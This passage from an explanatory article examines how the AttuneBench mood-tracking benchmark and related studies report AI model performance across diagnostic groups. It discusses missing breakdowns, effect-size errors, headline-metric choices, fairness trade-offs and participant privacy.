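| Overlap between groups | Opposite results cancel out in a merged group | Derivable: 23 conversations from people in both groups |
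| Every score for each group | A gain on one score hides a loss on another | Missing for Emotion F1 and intensity error |
| Tags per turn and untagged turns | Tagging habits look like model accuracy | Missing by diagnosis |
| Chance level for the emotion scores | Lucky guesses look like skill | Missing |
| Human predictions for each group | The model gets the blame for feelings nobody could infer | Missing: the pilot had one conversation from each condition group |
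| Intervals computed over people | Differences between individuals look like effects of a diagnosis | Missing: the intervals resample conversations |
| Direction of intensity errors | The model consistently underestimates one group's distress | Missing |
| Scores within each type of mood change | A different mix of conversations looks like a difference in accuracy | Missing by diagnosis |
| Ranking of models in each group | The best model on average does badly for one group | Derivable for the Composite, missing for Emotion VA |

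Eight of the 12 items are wholly or partly missing, but only the human comparison would require people to do new work. Researchers could fill in the other seven from the released conversations and the models' predictions, though intervals computed across 11 participants would still be unreliable.

A report should also name its groups accurately. In the main text, Lubrano and colleagues call the participants without a diagnosis "neurotypical", a word that usually describes people who don't have autism, ADHD or a similar condition. People with depression can therefore be neurotypical, and some participants without a diagnosis may be autistic. "Reported no diagnosis" would be more accurate, because the researchers know only what participants reported.

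Readers also need to know how much scores vary within a group to judge whether a difference is large. The appendix gives the 2.04-point difference for anxiety/depression an effect size of η² = 0.18, which would mean that group membership explains 18% of the variation in scores. This is almost certainly a mistake, and a published standard deviation would have made it easy to spot. An η² of 0.18 would imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, yet the easier half of the conversations outscored the harder half by 8 to 14 points, and the averages of two halves can't differ by more than two standard deviations. The 0.18 is probably a correlation, in which case group membership explains about 3% of the variation (0.18²).

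Lubrano and colleagues still reported far more about AttuneBench than is usual. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, only 16% of which included any statistical testing. Lubrano and colleagues corrected their main comparisons for multiple testing, released the conversations and scoring scripts, and published a long list of limitations. Readers can work out how few people are in each group only because they also published a table of results for each participant.

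In the human pilot, they also checked whether annotators made better predictions for participants who resembled them. With two annotators, sharing a participant's gender correlated at 0.78 with accuracy in predicting the behaviour the participant wanted. With a third annotator, the correlation fell to 0.40 and was no longer statistically significant. They published both figures to discourage others from reading too much into small samples, and the diagnosis results deserve the same caution.

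### Why a good model can score unequally

A gap in scores between groups doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats them differently. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually score differently across them. The best achievable score depends on the data, which usually differ between groups.

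Suppose two groups of users write similar messages about an upcoming presentation, and 90% of the first group tag their feeling as "nervous" and 10% as "scared", while 60% of the second group tag "nervous" and 40% "scared". If the text doesn't show which of the two a user feels, a model will be right most often by predicting "nervous" every time. It will be right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, even though it treats both groups the same way.

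A developer could misuse this argument to excuse almost any gap. The 60% limit applies only to this text and this list of words. A chatbot might do much better if it asked "Are you worried about how it will go, or frightened of standing up there?", or if the benchmark let people describe the feeling themselves. Anyone who calls a gap unavoidable should first show that careful human readers can't close it either. Equal scores don't prove equal treatment, because if one group's feelings are easier to infer, a model that scores the same for both groups is doing worse than it could for that group.

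The same paper studies weighted evaluation, which adjusts for differences in the mix of cases, such as the different mixes of mood changes in AttuneBench's two groups.

Weighting can also hide a real difference between groups. If depression makes moods more likely to worsen during a conversation, depressed users will have more of the conversations in which models track mood badly. It makes sense to publish both the weighted and unweighted scores, since the unweighted score measures how well the model tracks mood in the conversations these users actually have.

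The usual approach calculates each group's score separately, which gives very uncertain results for small groups, so they need a different method. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a regression to estimate performance across groups. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and the method can also help identify harmless reasons for differences between groups.

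A method like this could suit people with combinations of conditions, such as ADHD and anxiety, because data from other groups on each condition can inform the estimate for the combination. But it can't replace recruiting more people. AttuneBench's 20 conversations from people with only autism or ADHD come from one or two participants, too few for any regression to estimate how much such people differ from one another.

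### Headlining the average, the gap or the worst-served group

Most readers will remember only one number from an evaluation, and each possible headline score favours a different kind of model. The table shows four possible headline scores based on AttuneBench's Composite. The last is calculated from the published averages.

| Headline | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average over all conversations | Opus 4.6 | 54.3 |
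| Smallest difference between no diagnosis and any diagnosis | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 points |
| Highest score for whichever of these two groups does worse | Opus 4.6 | 53.8 |
| Highest score for people with autism/ADHD only | GPT-5.5 | 51.0 |

The gap is the figure most likely to mislead when reported alone. Grok 4 has the second-smallest gap, at 0.54 points, but it also has the lowest average of all 11 models and is mediocre for both groups. A user with a diagnosis would be better off with Opus 4.6, which has twice the gap but scores more than four points higher for diagnosed users.

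Reporting the worst-served group's score first directs attention to the people with the most to gain, but the ranking of models then depends on how researchers define the groups. Opus 4.6 ranks first when there are two groups, while GPT-5.5 does when autism/ADHD is separated out. The lowest measured score also tends to be below that group's true score, because small groups produce extreme averages by chance. If four groups all had a true score of 50 and each estimate had a standard error of 2, the lowest of the four estimates would average about 48.

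An evaluation should probably report each group's score first, along with the number of people in the group. Readers can then easily see the gap between groups, and are less likely to mistake a small gap for good performance.

Publishing each group's scores also shows when a developer has closed a gap by making the model worse. In the example with the presentation, a model could reach equal accuracy by predicting "scared" for 37.5% of the first group's messages. Its accuracy for that group would fall from 90% to 60%, while its accuracy for the second group would stay at 60%. Similarly, AttuneBench's gap would disappear if Emotion VA for participants without a diagnosis fell to 0.202. The models would then track those six participants' moods less well, without tracking anyone else's better.

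*FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce gender gaps in depression detection. Two models classified people from interview transcripts and measurements of their voices and faces. The share of depressed people detected differed between men and others by 31 percentage points in one model and 11 in the other. The researchers then added a training penalty for relying on features closely linked to gender.

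Both gaps fell to zero because both models now classified everyone as not depressed. This made them useless for detecting depression in people of any gender, but their accuracy was still 69.6%, because 69.6% of the people in the test weren't depressed.

The same paper shows why readers should check an abstract's claims against the results table. According to the abstract, instructions to ignore gender and race gave the model Qwen2-VL "perfect equal opportunity" but severely reduced its accuracy. But there was already no equal-opportunity gap before the instructions, because the model had labelled 54 of 56 people as depressed, including all 17 who were. Accuracy was already 33.9% before the instructions and fell only to 32.1% after them.

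Chiang and colleagues recommend always reporting fairness alongside Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 for a model that gives everyone the same answer, so reporting it would have revealed the first failure. In mood tracking, reporting how far each group's score is above chance would reveal the same problem.

### Small groups, merged conditions and privacy

The minimum group size depends on how much people differ and how large a gap matters. But an average over one or two people describes only those people, and evaluators shouldn't report it as a result for autism or ADHD. Leaving the group out is also misleading, since readers may assume that the overall score applies to it. An entry such as "two people, too few to estimate" makes clear that nobody has tested the model properly for this group.

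Merging conditions makes a group larger but can hide opposite results, as it did with AttuneBench's autism/ADHD group. Researchers should decide whether to merge conditions before they see the scores, and should also publish results for each condition where the groups are large enough. If those results point in different directions, researchers shouldn't present the merged average as the main result.

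Privacy limits how much detail an evaluation can publish. AttuneBench's consent statement promised participants that public results would be anonymised so that nobody could identify them. The team encouraged participants to leave out or change identifying details, and checked every conversation by hand for any that remained. But the public dataset contains full transcripts about subjects such as debt, breakups and family, and a friend might still recognise a participant's story.

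Readers can then infer from the group totals that the person with 50 conversations reported anxiety or depression. The figures that show how weak a sample is can therefore also reveal a participant's diagnosis. With 60 people per group, this risk would largely disappear because the totals would no longer point to one person.

Researchers with a small sample could publish the number of people in each group and the largest share of conversations that came from one person. They could share the file linking transcripts to diagnoses only with researchers who sign an access agreement. This would slow independent checks and deter some people from doing them. Researchers should at least ask participants separately whether a diagnosis may appear beside their transcripts, because nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset.

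### What other benchmarks and official rules require

Two other recent benchmarks related to mental health don't appear to report results by condition. ImpactBench, from MIT Media Lab, tests how ten models affect users' wellbeing in 48,540 simulated conversations, with another model playing the user. It separates results for teenagers and adults, but the project's description mentions no breakdown by mental-health condition.

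The age comparison shows why such a breakdown should cover individual scores. Overall differences between teen and adult conversations were modest, but models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves than they were to offer them to adults. They were also 20.0 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without encouraging dependence.

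ImpactBench could probably add simulated users with depression or ADHD easily. That would test how chatbots respond to a language model's idea of these conditions, but not how well they track mood, because a simulated user provides no report of a real feeling to compare with the prediction.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tests 20 models on 610 conversations relevant to mental health, selected from the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. Its abstract compares the models and the AI judges that scored them, but gives no results by users' condition. Even a high score on conversations about mental health wouldn't show how a model does with people who have a condition, because someone asking about depression may be worried about a sister, and users who have depression may be asking about something unrelated, such as a recipe.

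AI companies could publish results for each diagnostic group in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. They would need volunteers who agree to share a diagnosis and report their mood. Guessing diagnoses from users' chats instead would invade their privacy and probably miss the people whose condition is hardest to detect in text.

The closest official rule is probably Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (2024). For systems the Act classes as high-risk, it requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. A chatbot that infers mood only from typed text probably falls outside the Act's category of emotion recognition systems, because Article 3 limits that category to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. It could still count as high-risk for another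 reason, such as being a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Lubrano and colleagues have guidelines for publishing AttuneBench results, although they have no technical means of enforcing them. They ask researchers to state whether the model saw participants' profiles or wrote out its reasoning, but they don't ask for scores by diagnosis. Adding that request would take little work, because the team has already produced such a breakdown for the first 11 models.
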